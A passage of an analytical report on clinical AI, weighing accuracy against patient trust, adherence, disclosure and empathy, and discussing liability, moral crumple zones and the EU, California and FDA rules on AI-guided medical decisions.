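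Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely with CONCERN. Rossetti and colleagues interpret this as staff acting earlier on patients who were getting worse, which would help explain the lower mortality. The transfers also complicate the count of deaths, because the 2024 version of the analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event. It therefore counted a patient who died in intensive care after an unplanned transfer as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN units had roughly 58 more transfers than they would have had at the other units' rate, and about 133 fewer deaths. Even if all 58 of those patients had died, those deaths would account for less than half of the difference.

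Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, and the researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that shift. They adjusted for time in intensive care, but a trial that kept each patient in one group would be easier to interpret. A reduction of a third is very large for an icon on a screen, and it needs repeating in other hospitals. Still, CONCERN is much simpler software than the LLM in the Kenyan trial, and that trial could not show any effect on patients' health. CONCERN may have done better because it gave physicians information they didn't have about patients in real danger.

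The trial can be read as vindicating the nurses, whose worry contained information that could save lives and that hospitals had been ignoring. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. On a less flattering reading, nurses now only supply observations, and the algorithm sets how much those observations count. The psychiatrists whose impressions went into a 1941 scale for predicting recovery had the same role.

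Both readings are partly right, because noticing evidence and weighing it are separate skills. We can't tell from the trial how much the algorithm added to the nurses' worry, because no unit tried giving nurses a button to alert the physician when they were worried. If the button worked as well as the algorithm, the main lesson would be that physicians should listen to nurses.

Treating nurses as sensors also has risks that a thermometer doesn't. A nurse on an understaffed ward may be very worried about a patient but have no time for an extra check, so the software could rate that patient as safe. A nurse who sees a green icon might check less often, which could keep the icon green. That would be the typhoid physician's mistake in reverse, because a reassuring prediction would reduce the chance of finding evidence against it. Rossetti and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit outweighed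 any such effect during the trial year, but nurses' habits could change over a longer period.

### Missing inputs and the need for a person

A clinician may detect something that an AI misses because nobody gave the AI the information. The Belgian doctors reacted to children who didn't laugh, breathed oddly or seemed drowsy. A camera and microphone could record all of this, and the AI could ask about the parents' worry. Google's AI co-clinician was still worse than experienced physicians at recognizing warning signs in simulated video visits, but better models and equipment could close that gap. This kind of intuition is a good reason to keep a physician now, but it gives us little reason to expect that hospitals will always need one.

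Other information becomes available only when a person is there. A physician learns that an abdomen is rigid by pressing on it, and someone would have to do that even if an AI made the diagnosis. A patient may admit how much he drinks to a nurse who has looked after him for a week, after denying it on a form. Another might find it easier to tell a computer. A better camera would not capture this information, because what patients reveal depends on who or what is asking.

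This still doesn't settle who should decide. The person who presses on the abdomen can report what she feels and leave the diagnosis to the AI. She needs the authority to stop the AI only when she can't put what she noticed into a form it can use, or doesn't have time to. But if a hospital removes her because the AI is more accurate, the AI may become less accurate without her observations. For example, if a hospital replaced its nurses with bedside monitors, CONCERN would lose the extra checks and comments it uses to calculate its score.

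## Whether trust in a physician improves health, and whether it needs a human

If a nurse can press on the patient's abdomen and an AI can make the diagnosis, the case for keeping a physician in charge of decisions has to rest on something besides accuracy. One possibility is that patients who trust the person treating them behave differently and get better as a result.

If the woman whose blood-pressure tablet may be causing her headache trusts whoever is treating her, she may disclose that she has been drinking more than usual. She may accept a new tablet, take it every day, and return if it makes her dizzy instead of stopping it without telling anyone. The headache may also trouble her less once someone she believes has told her it is harmless. Reassurance could help her even if nothing else in her care changed, but following a plan helps only if the plan is good.

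### When adherence outweighs accuracy

Suppose a patient benefits only if the diagnosis is right and she follows the treatment. If patients are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, then

share of patients who benefit = accuracy × adherence,

where adherence is the share of patients who follow the treatment. In this invented example, the AI is more accurate, but patients follow the physician's advice more often.

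| | Accuracy | Adherence | Follow a right plan | Follow a wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides | 80% | 75% | 60% | 15% |
| AI decides | 90% | 60% | 54% | 6% |
| AI decides, patients follow it as they would a physician | 90% | 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% |

The physician helps more patients despite making twice as many mistakes. The AI would help as many if its patients' adherence rose to 66.7%, because 0.90 × 0.667 = 0.60.

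To replace these numbers with real ones, researchers would have to assign patients at random to a physician or an AI. They would then measure how many diagnoses were right, as judged by someone other than that physician or AI, and how many of the correctly diagnosed patients followed the treatment. Pharmacy records would be better evidence of whether patients followed it than their own reports. The researchers would also have to measure patients' health, since the formula leaves out reassurance and treats every benefit as equal.

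Trust also makes patients more likely to follow bad advice, as the last column shows. If a wrong plan does as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit is 60 − 15 = 45 for the physician and 54 − 6 = 48 for the AI. The AI has the higher net benefit whenever a wrong plan does more than two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. Higher adherence is therefore a weaker argument for the physician where wrong treatment is dangerous.

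The bottom row has the best result, where an accurate AI makes the decision and patients follow it as they would a physician's. A hospital might achieve this by having a trusted person explain the AI's plan, but only if patients still trust that person after learning that the AI made the decision.

### Trials of better relationships

Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, looked for randomized trials that changed how clinicians related to patients and then measured the patients' health. They left out trials that measured only satisfaction or adherence, and those in which one group had longer visits. Thirteen trials qualified. Many trained clinicians to communicate better, which can include asking open questions and not interrupting.

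Better relationships improved health by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11), which was unlikely to be due to chance (p = .02). If one patient were picked at random from each group, the patient with the better relationship would have the better outcome about 53 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the relationship made no difference. For blood pressure with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference would be less than 2 points.

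Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only d = 0.06. This comparison makes the relationship's effect look more important than it is, because heart attacks are rare and serious. A drug that cut deaths from 2% to 1% would prevent half of them, but its d would be only about 0.08. Many of the 13 trials measured pain, weight or quality of life, where few patients would notice an effect of d = 0.11.

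Only five of the 13 trials changed the relationship and nothing else. The other eight added extras such as leaflets for patients or monthly performance reports for physicians, which may have caused some of the benefit. In two trials, the researchers told clinicians in the comparison group to be less empathic or more controlling than usual, so these trials compared good relationships with deliberately poor ones. But the trials could also understate the benefit, because a communication course may improve a relationship much less than ten years of treating the same patient.

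The trials also compared clinicians with other clinicians, so they show roughly how much patients gain when a clinician relates to them better, but not how much they would lose without a clinician.

The evidence on reassurance is older and weaker. *Healing in a Social Context* describes a 2001 review by Di Blasi and colleagues, who concluded that practitioners were more effective when they were warm and told patients they would soon recover than when they were impersonal or uncertain. But most of the 25 trials in the review were of poor quality, and only four combined warmth with information. Physicians also can't honestly promise every patient a quick recovery.

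### Trust, satisfaction and measured health

Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues studied trust more directly in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (2017). They combined 47 studies that used a questionnaire to measure patients' trust in a professional, and expressed the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with trust |
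|---|---|
| Satisfaction with care | 0.57 |
| Health-related quality of life | 0.18 |
| Health behaviors that patients reported, such as taking medication | 0.14 |
| Symptoms | 0.13 |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | −0.02 |

Patients who trust their clinicians are much more satisfied, but their objective health is no better. Trust also correlates with symptoms and behavior, though less strongly than with satisfaction. Trust may not be the cause, because most of the studies apparently measured trust and health at the same time, and only four are known to have measured trust first. For example, a patient may trust her physician because her pain has gone.

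Even a correlation of 0.14 could matter. If half of all patients trusted their physician and half took their tablets, this correlation would mean that 57% of the trusting patients took them, compared with 43% of the others. That 14-point gap is close to the 15 points in the invented example. But the gap is between patients who trust a human professional more and those who trust one less, and patients may trust an AI for different reasons.

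The studies found no correlation between trust and objective health, but trust could still have a small effect by making patients more likely to take their tablets. Trust has a correlation of 0.14 with adherence. If adherence had a correlation of 0.2 with lower blood pressure, the correlation between trust and lower blood pressure through this route would be only 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. The plausible range for objective outcomes, −0.08 to 0.03, just includes that value. The studies therefore make a large benefit to measured health unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one.

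### Seeing the same physician for years

Trust may take longer to develop than most trials last. Researchers therefore study continuity of care, often measured as the share of a patient's visits with the same physician. Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Continuity of care with doctors*, found 22 studies from nine countries on continuity and mortality. In 18 of them, patients with greater continuity were significantly less likely to die. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate.

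A later review, *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, covered only general practitioners (GPs) and their ordinary patients. Engström, André and colleagues (2025) concluded from four studies of 5.6 million people that higher continuity probably reduces premature deaths by 10% to 15%. Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021) found the largest reduction in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, which covered nearly all Norwegians. Compared with patients in their first year with a GP, the odds of dying were 8% lower for those who had kept the same GP for two or three years, and 25% lower after more than 15 years.

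None of the studies assigned continuity at random, so something else may explain both the continuity and the lower mortality. People who keep one GP for 15 years have probably not moved often, and may have steadier lives in other ways. Serious illness raises mortality and also disrupts continuity, because it sends patients to specialists and emergency departments. If continuity did cause the lower mortality, the benefit would easily be large enough to justify keeping a physician.

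Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring continuity first and counting deaths later. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* did this for Norwegians with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes breathing difficult. Patients who saw their own GP for less than a quarter of their visits about the disease were 47% more likely to die in the next two years than those who did so for at least three quarters. But patients with the worst lungs may have more attacks at night and on weekends, when their own GP is off duty, so low continuity could be a sign of severe disease.

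The result can also depend on how researchers define continuity. *Mortality and continuity of care* (Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues, 2018) studied 51,717 Austrians who took diabetes drugs and found no association between continuity with a GP and mortality. When the study counted visits to all kinds of doctors, patients with higher continuity were more likely to die, perhaps because some of them rarely saw the specialists they needed.

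Another review, *Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes among patients with diabetes*, found that patients with high continuity died less often and had fewer complications, but did hardly any better on other health indicators. If a trusted physician saves lives by getting patients to take their tablets, those indicators should improve too. The mismatch suggests that healthier patients find it easier to keep the same physician.

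Even if continuity saves lives, trust may not be the main reason. Engström and colleagues note that a GP who sees a patient repeatedly knows the patient's usual appearance and feels more responsible for him. An AI with a good record of earlier visits could supply some of this knowledge, though not the sense of responsibility. Engström and colleagues also note that a GP who has grown close to a patient may avoid difficult subjects, which can delay a diagnosis.

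The continuity studies are therefore a reason to be careful about replacing a physician whom the patient has known for years. They are a much weaker reason to keep a physician the patient doesn't know, since patients who see a different physician every time already lack continuity.

### The Oakland experiment

The best evidence that a physician can change what patients do comes from an experiment in Oakland, California. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets and offered them a free health check. At the clinic, a tablet randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black, and showed him the doctor's photograph and a standard description. The man chose which services he wanted, and could change his choices after meeting the doctor.

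On the tablet, men chose about the same number of services whether or not their doctor was Black. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up the services. The gap was largest for tests that needed blood, at 20 points for the diabetes test (roughly 61% against 41%) and 26 points for the cholesterol test (roughly 63% against 37%).

The doctors' job was to encourage every man to accept every service, so diagnostic skill had little to do with the difference. Alsan and colleagues attribute it mainly to better communication. Men talked more about their health with Black doctors, particularly the men who went on to have a blood test. It seems unlikely that the Black doctors were simply better at persuading anyone. Twelve people of other backgrounds who came to the clinic were less likely to accept the blood tests and flu shot from a Black doctor,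 though that is a very small sample. The main result also held when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful of the other doctors.

The experiment supports part of the physician's case, because talking with a doctor led men to accept tests they would otherwise have refused. But it counts against the idea that any human will do, because far fewer men accepted blood tests from the other doctors, who were also human. The experiment had no AI group, so it can't show whether an AI would have done better or worse than the less persuasive doctors.

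The men also rated both groups of doctors equally highly on feedback forms, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies of AI that ask people only for ratings.

Alsan and colleagues calculate that Black doctors could reduce the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and white men by 19%. This projection relies on simulations that assume everyone who tests positive gets the recommended treatment and follows it. The experiment itself measured which services men accepted on one day.

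### Empathic replies from an AI

Patients can't see whether a clinician cares about them, so they judge by what she says and does. In writing, AI now seems to convey care better than clinicians do. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared the empathy of AI's and clinicians' replies, and raters preferred the AI's in 13. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Both exceptions were in dermatology.

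In the earliest of these studies, raters compared replies to health questions on Reddit and judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathic, but only 4.6% of the physicians'. Length may explain part of this gap, because physicians who answer strangers for free may write only a line or two, while a chatbot can write several paragraphs. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies were rated more compassionate. In a study of reconstructive surgery that Howcroft and colleagues include, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the clinicians', but its brief replies did not differ significantly.

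The raters were also clinicians, students or other people standing in for the patients who had asked the questions. They read text without hearing a voice, so they could not give credit to a physician who says little but sits down beside a frightened patient.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that chatbots are not empathic at all, and that patients need recognition, which is more basic than empathy. Chatbots may well lack empathy, but whether that matters for health depends on how empathy works. If kind words calm a patient whatever their source, an AI's may be enough. But if they calm her because she believes that someone has noticed her suffering, they may stop working when she learns that an AI wrote them.

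### What happens when people know that AI is involved

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested this by varying only the stated author of the advice. Across two experiments, 2,280 participants read the same four exchanges about health problems such as reflux disease. The researchers told some of them that a physician had written the replies, others that an AI had, and the rest that a physician and an AI had worked together.

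People rated the advice as less empathic and less reliable if they thought AI was involved, though they found it just as easy to understand. The differences were small, between 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations in the first experiment. This is about a third of the AI's advantage in Howcroft and colleagues' review, so patients might still find an AI's reply more empathic than a physician's even when they know an AI wrote it. That is a rough guess, because the two figures come from different raters and replies.

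The "physician and AI" label did no better than the "AI" label. In the second experiment, it explained that a licensed physician had revised the chatbot's replies, which is close to having a human in the loop. If patients react this way, a hospital may not gain much trust by adding a physician's review. But the wording may matter. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted the combination of physician and AI more after being assured that humans would keep making the decisions.

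People in the second experiment also said they were less willing to follow advice that involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Suppose 75% of patients would follow a plan they thought was a physician's, and a drop of 0.31 carried over fully into behavior. If willingness follows a bell curve, about 64% would then follow the same plan when they thought AI was involved, just below the 66.7% the AI needs to match the physician in the invented example. But the participants were imagining someone else's problem. When they could save a link to the service, about the same share did so whether they thought it was an AI (18.5%) or a physician (19.3%).

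Physicians can also lose trust by using AI. The same three researchers showed 1,276 adults a portrayal of a physician and varied whether it mentioned AI (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Trust ratings averaged 3.88 when it did not, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. People were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI, even if only for administrative work. Patients have little reason to worry about software that handles paperwork, so some of this reaction is probably a general dislike of AI rather than a judgment about safety.

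The American College of Physicians advises telling patients when AI is used in their care, but these results suggest that doing so may reduce trust somewhat. The hospital could avoid that loss only by hiding the AI, and trust that depends on hiding something fails Annette Baier's test.

In a 2026 experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from a nurse rather than an AI, but it mattered more whether the advice seemed intuitive. This is worrying for both human and AI advisers, because patients need trust most when the right advice is not what they expected, for example when a man with back pain should keep moving instead of resting.

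### What people tell a machine

The argument from trust assumes that patients tell a trusted physician more. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues surveyed two groups of US adults for *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (2018). They found that 61% of one group and 81% of the other had at some time withheld relevant information from a clinician, such as that they disagreed with the clinician's advice or did not understand the instructions. Those who did often said they did not want the clinician to judge or lecture them.

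A patient may hide his drinking because he cares what his physician thinks of him. He has less reason to be embarrassed in front of a machine. Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues tested this in *It's only a computer* (2014), in which an animated interviewer on a screen asked people personal questions. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, made less effort to look good, and expressed sadness more openly.

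The belief that nobody was watching made the difference, which complicates keeping a human on the loop. A patient who knows that a clinician is monitoring the conversation, as a physician did with every one of AMIE's, may be as guarded as he would be in the clinician's office. Patients may also hold back if the AI sends its notes to their physician, or if they think an insurer or a technology company will read what they say.

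An AI could therefore be better than a physician at getting some kinds of information, such as how much a patient drinks. But patients may want to tell a person about a bereavement, because a person can be moved by it.

### What patients choose

People choosing between medical visits care about both accuracy and the presence of a clinician. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that they had a rash and that an AI would diagnose it from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two visits that differed at random in six features, including how well the AI performed and whether a clinician was present.

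A clinician's presence raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. An AI that was better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points, compared with one that was worse than a general practitioner. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* gives these figures as percentages, which makes them sound smaller than they are. Because people chose one visit from each pair, the average chance was 50%. The chances for each feature must therefore have been roughly these:

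| Feature of the visit | Chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| No clinician present | 41% |
| Clinician present | 59% |
| AI worse than a general practitioner | 31% |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | 50% |
| AI about the same as a specialist | 56% |
| AI better than a specialist | 63% |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. That is true over the whole range, but much of the effect comes from avoiding an AI worse than a general practitioner, which no hospital should be using anyway. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist raised the chance by 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points that a clinician added. A patient offered a good AI with a clinician or an excellent AI without one might well choose the clinician, although the experiment did not test particular combinations.

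The experiment also can't show why people wanted the clinician. They were told only that she would be present, not that she could override the AI. Some may have wanted a second opinion, and others may have just wanted someone to talk to, who wouldn't have to be a physician.

An older result suggests that people favor a human provider when their choice has consequences. According to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, Chiara Longoni and Andrea Bonezzi found that 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a human provider, compared with 26% for one by an AI. Most preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. But Longoni and Bonezzi did this work before ChatGPT was released, when few people had discussed their health with an AI.

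### Preferences that may fade

A preference for physicians that comes from unfamiliarity with AI should weaken as people use AI. Patients who talked to AMIE, for example, thought better of AI afterward. Trust in physicians also changes. Roy Perlis and colleagues report in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) that the share of US adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. People who lack trust delay seeking care and getting vaccinated, according to *Meeting the challenges of the 21st century*.

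People who lose trust in physicians do not necessarily trust AI instead, and a patient who distrusts a hospital has good reason to distrust the AI it chose. In *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt found that about two thirds of the US adults they surveyed had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly.

Patients' stated views of AI also only partly predict how they use it. In the trials, a voice-based AI for insulin and AI eye exams for young people both improved adherence by far more than the 15 points in the invented example. That doesn't show that patients trusted the AI more than a clinician, because the AI was also far more convenient.

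Patients follow some machines more readily than others, however. In the trial by Unsworth and colleagues, they accepted insulin doses from an ordinary calculator more often than doses from an AI. Both were software, so the absence of a human can't explain the difference. Patients may have understood the calculator better, or noticed that some of the AI's doses were wrong.

To find out whether patients have a lasting need for a human, researchers would have to follow them after the novelty of AI had worn off. The need would be real if patients who had used an accurate AI for several years still followed its advice less often than a physician's, or came back less often when they felt worse, and their health suffered. If they only said that they would rather see a physician, hospitals would still have a reason to offer one, as they do with private rooms, but not to forbid other patients from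 choosing the AI.

### Trust that the adviser deserves

Patients are poor judges of an adviser's competence, so their trust can be misplaced. Bracic and colleagues cite research in which patients' trust in clinicians was associated with how empathic and communicative the clinicians seemed, rather than directly with how competent they were. People can also misplace their trust in AI. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues found that people rated even inaccurate AI replies as trustworthy and were inclined to follow them.

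If wrong advice harms patients as much as right advice helps them, raising adherence from 60% to 75% would have no net benefit when the adviser is right half the time, because for every additional patient helped, another would be harmed. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, nine more patients would benefit for each one harmed. Whether a hospital should try to increase trust therefore depends on how good its advice is, whoever gives it.

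A company can make patients trust its AI more by having it write longer and warmer replies, without improving its diagnoses. A hospital can also raise trust without improving decisions, by putting a physician's name on ones she barely reads. People in the Michigan experiment had a better basis for their choices, because the researchers told them how well each AI performed. Bracic and colleagues point out that real patients rarely get that information.

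## Who answers when an AI-guided decision harms a patient

When a physician's name is on a decision, the patient knows whom to blame if it goes wrong. Whether the physician deserves the blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a lump, or nodule, on a patient's thyroid ultrasound. It looks like a harmless cyst to her, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. She can accept the warning or override it, and either choice may turn out badly.

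If she accepts it, she will probably order a needle biopsy of the nodule. An unclear result can lead to unnecessary surgery. Even finding a real cancer doesn't always help. In *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported that by 2011 South Korea was diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times its 1993 rate, mainly because of screening, while deaths from the disease had hardly changed.

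If the physician overrides the AI's warning, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not ordering a biopsy. If the AI was right, the patient's treatment starts late and he can sue her for the delay.

| | The nodule is harmless | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the warning | The patient has a needless biopsy and perhaps surgery | The patient gets early treatment, which he may or may not have needed |
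| She overrides it | The patient avoids a biopsy | The patient's treatment is late, and his record shows that the AI warned her |

Only the outcome in the bottom right corner is likely to lead to a lawsuit. A patient may never learn that his biopsy was needless, and his physician can say she was being careful.

### The moral crumple zone

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible, and both go back to Aristotle. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known what they were doing or been at fault for not knowing. The endocrinologist has control, because she can refuse the biopsy. Her knowledge is less complete, because she can see the nodule but may not know why the AI flagged it or what share of its warnings are false. The hospital and the developer are better placed to find out that share, so they bear some of the responsibility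 if she doesn't know it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes what happens when people ignore these conditions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

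A physician who approves hundreds of AI outputs a day is in a similar position. Suppose she has an hour to review 300 of them, or 12 seconds each, and the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. She has to find three errors among 297 correct answers that look much the same. She has the authority to reject any output, but in practice she can't check them. A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarized in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), calls this kind of oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

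In a similar case involving simpler software, ProPublica reported in 2023 that physicians at the insurer Cigna had signed payment denials in batches after an algorithm flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine care.

A physician's signature on an AI-guided decision gives a harmed patient someone who can lose her license and an insurer that can pay him. It doesn't ensure that she reviewed his case carefully or can explain the decision afterward. It may also weaken his claim against the developer, who can argue that the physician was supposed to catch the error. Toro-Tobon objects that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

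Elish's idea doesn't excuse every physician, though. An endocrinologist who has 20 minutes with the patient and ignores an obvious warning is still at fault. But when a quota leaves the physician only 12 seconds, much of the blame shifts from her to whoever set the quota.

### Whom a patient can sue

In the United States, a patient who sues a physician for malpractice must show that the physician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this harmed the patient. If most endocrinologists would have left the nodule alone, a physician who did so has a good defense even if the AI's warning was right. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this encourages physicians to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. An AI that is better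 than usual practice is then of little use, because its value lies in the cases where its advice differs from that practice. But the standard may change. Once most endocrinologists follow such warnings, ignoring one could be negligent.

| Defendant | What the patient has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | She fell below the standard of care | Competent colleagues might have done the same |
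| Hospital | Its employee was negligent, or it chose, tested or staffed the AI badly | The patient rarely knows how the hospital chose the AI |
| Developer | The software was defective, or came without proper warnings | The developer can say that the physician made the decision |

The developer's defense has a basis in law. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the physician, who then decides what is right for the patient. Some US courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. The easier clearance that UpDoc received generally gives a company less protection.

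If no physician approves the decision, the developer has no intermediary to blame, so autonomous AI could make it easier to sue the company if the patient can prove a defect. The AMA has long held that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. That policy protects physicians, but it also puts the cost on the party that can fix the software.

Nobody knows how courts will divide the blame when an AI-guided decision harms a patient. The health law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that patients seem to have brought few claims over such harm, so judges have had few chances to settle the question.

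### How jurors judge a physician who disagreed with the AI

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react by asking more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The participants read the same facts except for what they learned about an AI. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

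| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist fared about 15 percentage points worse when she disagreed with a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly protect her, because the differences between the top two rows could easily be due to chance.

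When other participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73% to about half. The effect was smaller and uncertain in the cancer case. A hospital that records how often its AI raises false alarms may therefore protect its physicians in court as well as help them make decisions.

The participants answered a survey alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. They also knew that the radiologist had been wrong. Jurors see only the overrides that went badly, because nobody sues a radiologist for correctly ignoring a false alarm.

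In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a treatment harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. If the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the physician. Physicians who expect jurors to punish them for following an AI's unusual advice may therefore be too pessimistic.

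Legal risk can make a physician more or less likely to follow an AI's advice, and Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold gives a way to calculate the size of the effect. Suppose a needless biopsy harms the patient by 1 point and catching a cancer benefits him by 9 points. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. If the physician also counts a lawsuit over a missed cancer as a loss of 10 points, her threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%. She then accepts the AI's warnings about patients with a 7% chance of cancer, who would be better off without a biopsy.

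If she instead fears blame for ordering a needless procedure on a computer's advice, and counts the blame as a loss of 2 points, her threshold rises to (1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2 + 9) = 25%. She then rejects warnings about patients with a 20% chance of cancer, who need the biopsy. In both cases, she estimates the patient's risk correctly but makes the wrong choice for him because she is also protecting herself.

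### The rules in Europe, in California and at the FDA

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules come close to requiring that the overseer have both control and knowledge. They don't require a physician to approve each decision, so having a person monitor the system and intervene when needed could be enough.

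The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to start in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. That right covers listed uses, including emergency triage, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The patient with the nodule would probably not have this right.

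A patient who wants compensation will get more help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the software was defective and that the defect injured him. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that his claim is likely.

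Under the directive, a company can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. A developer whose defective AI misled a physician therefore remains liable to the patient even if the physician should have noticed the error. This directly remedies the moral crumple zone, at least financially. Negligence claims against the physician or the hospital still depend on each country's law, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove when AI was involved.

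Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. Insurers can still let software approve care, which is reasonable because a wrongful denial usually harms the patient more than a wrongful approval. But the law sets no minimum time for the review. A physician who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial might violate the requirement to consider the patient's own circumstances, but someone would first have to find out how long the review took.

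The FDA is considering whether to assess generative AI in a way loosely modeled on how physicians train and qualify. It published a discussion paper on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19 (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), so it binds nobody. The FDA suggests rating a device's risk by how autonomous the device is and how much harm a wrong output could do (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). It would then assess the device's competence before the device reached the market.

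Exams test a physician's competence, but she is held accountable in other ways, including by a licensing board, which can suspend her after patients complain. The FDA paper asks about monitoring devices after they go on sale, which would provide some of the same accountability. It leaves open who pays an injured patient, and Owens writes that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

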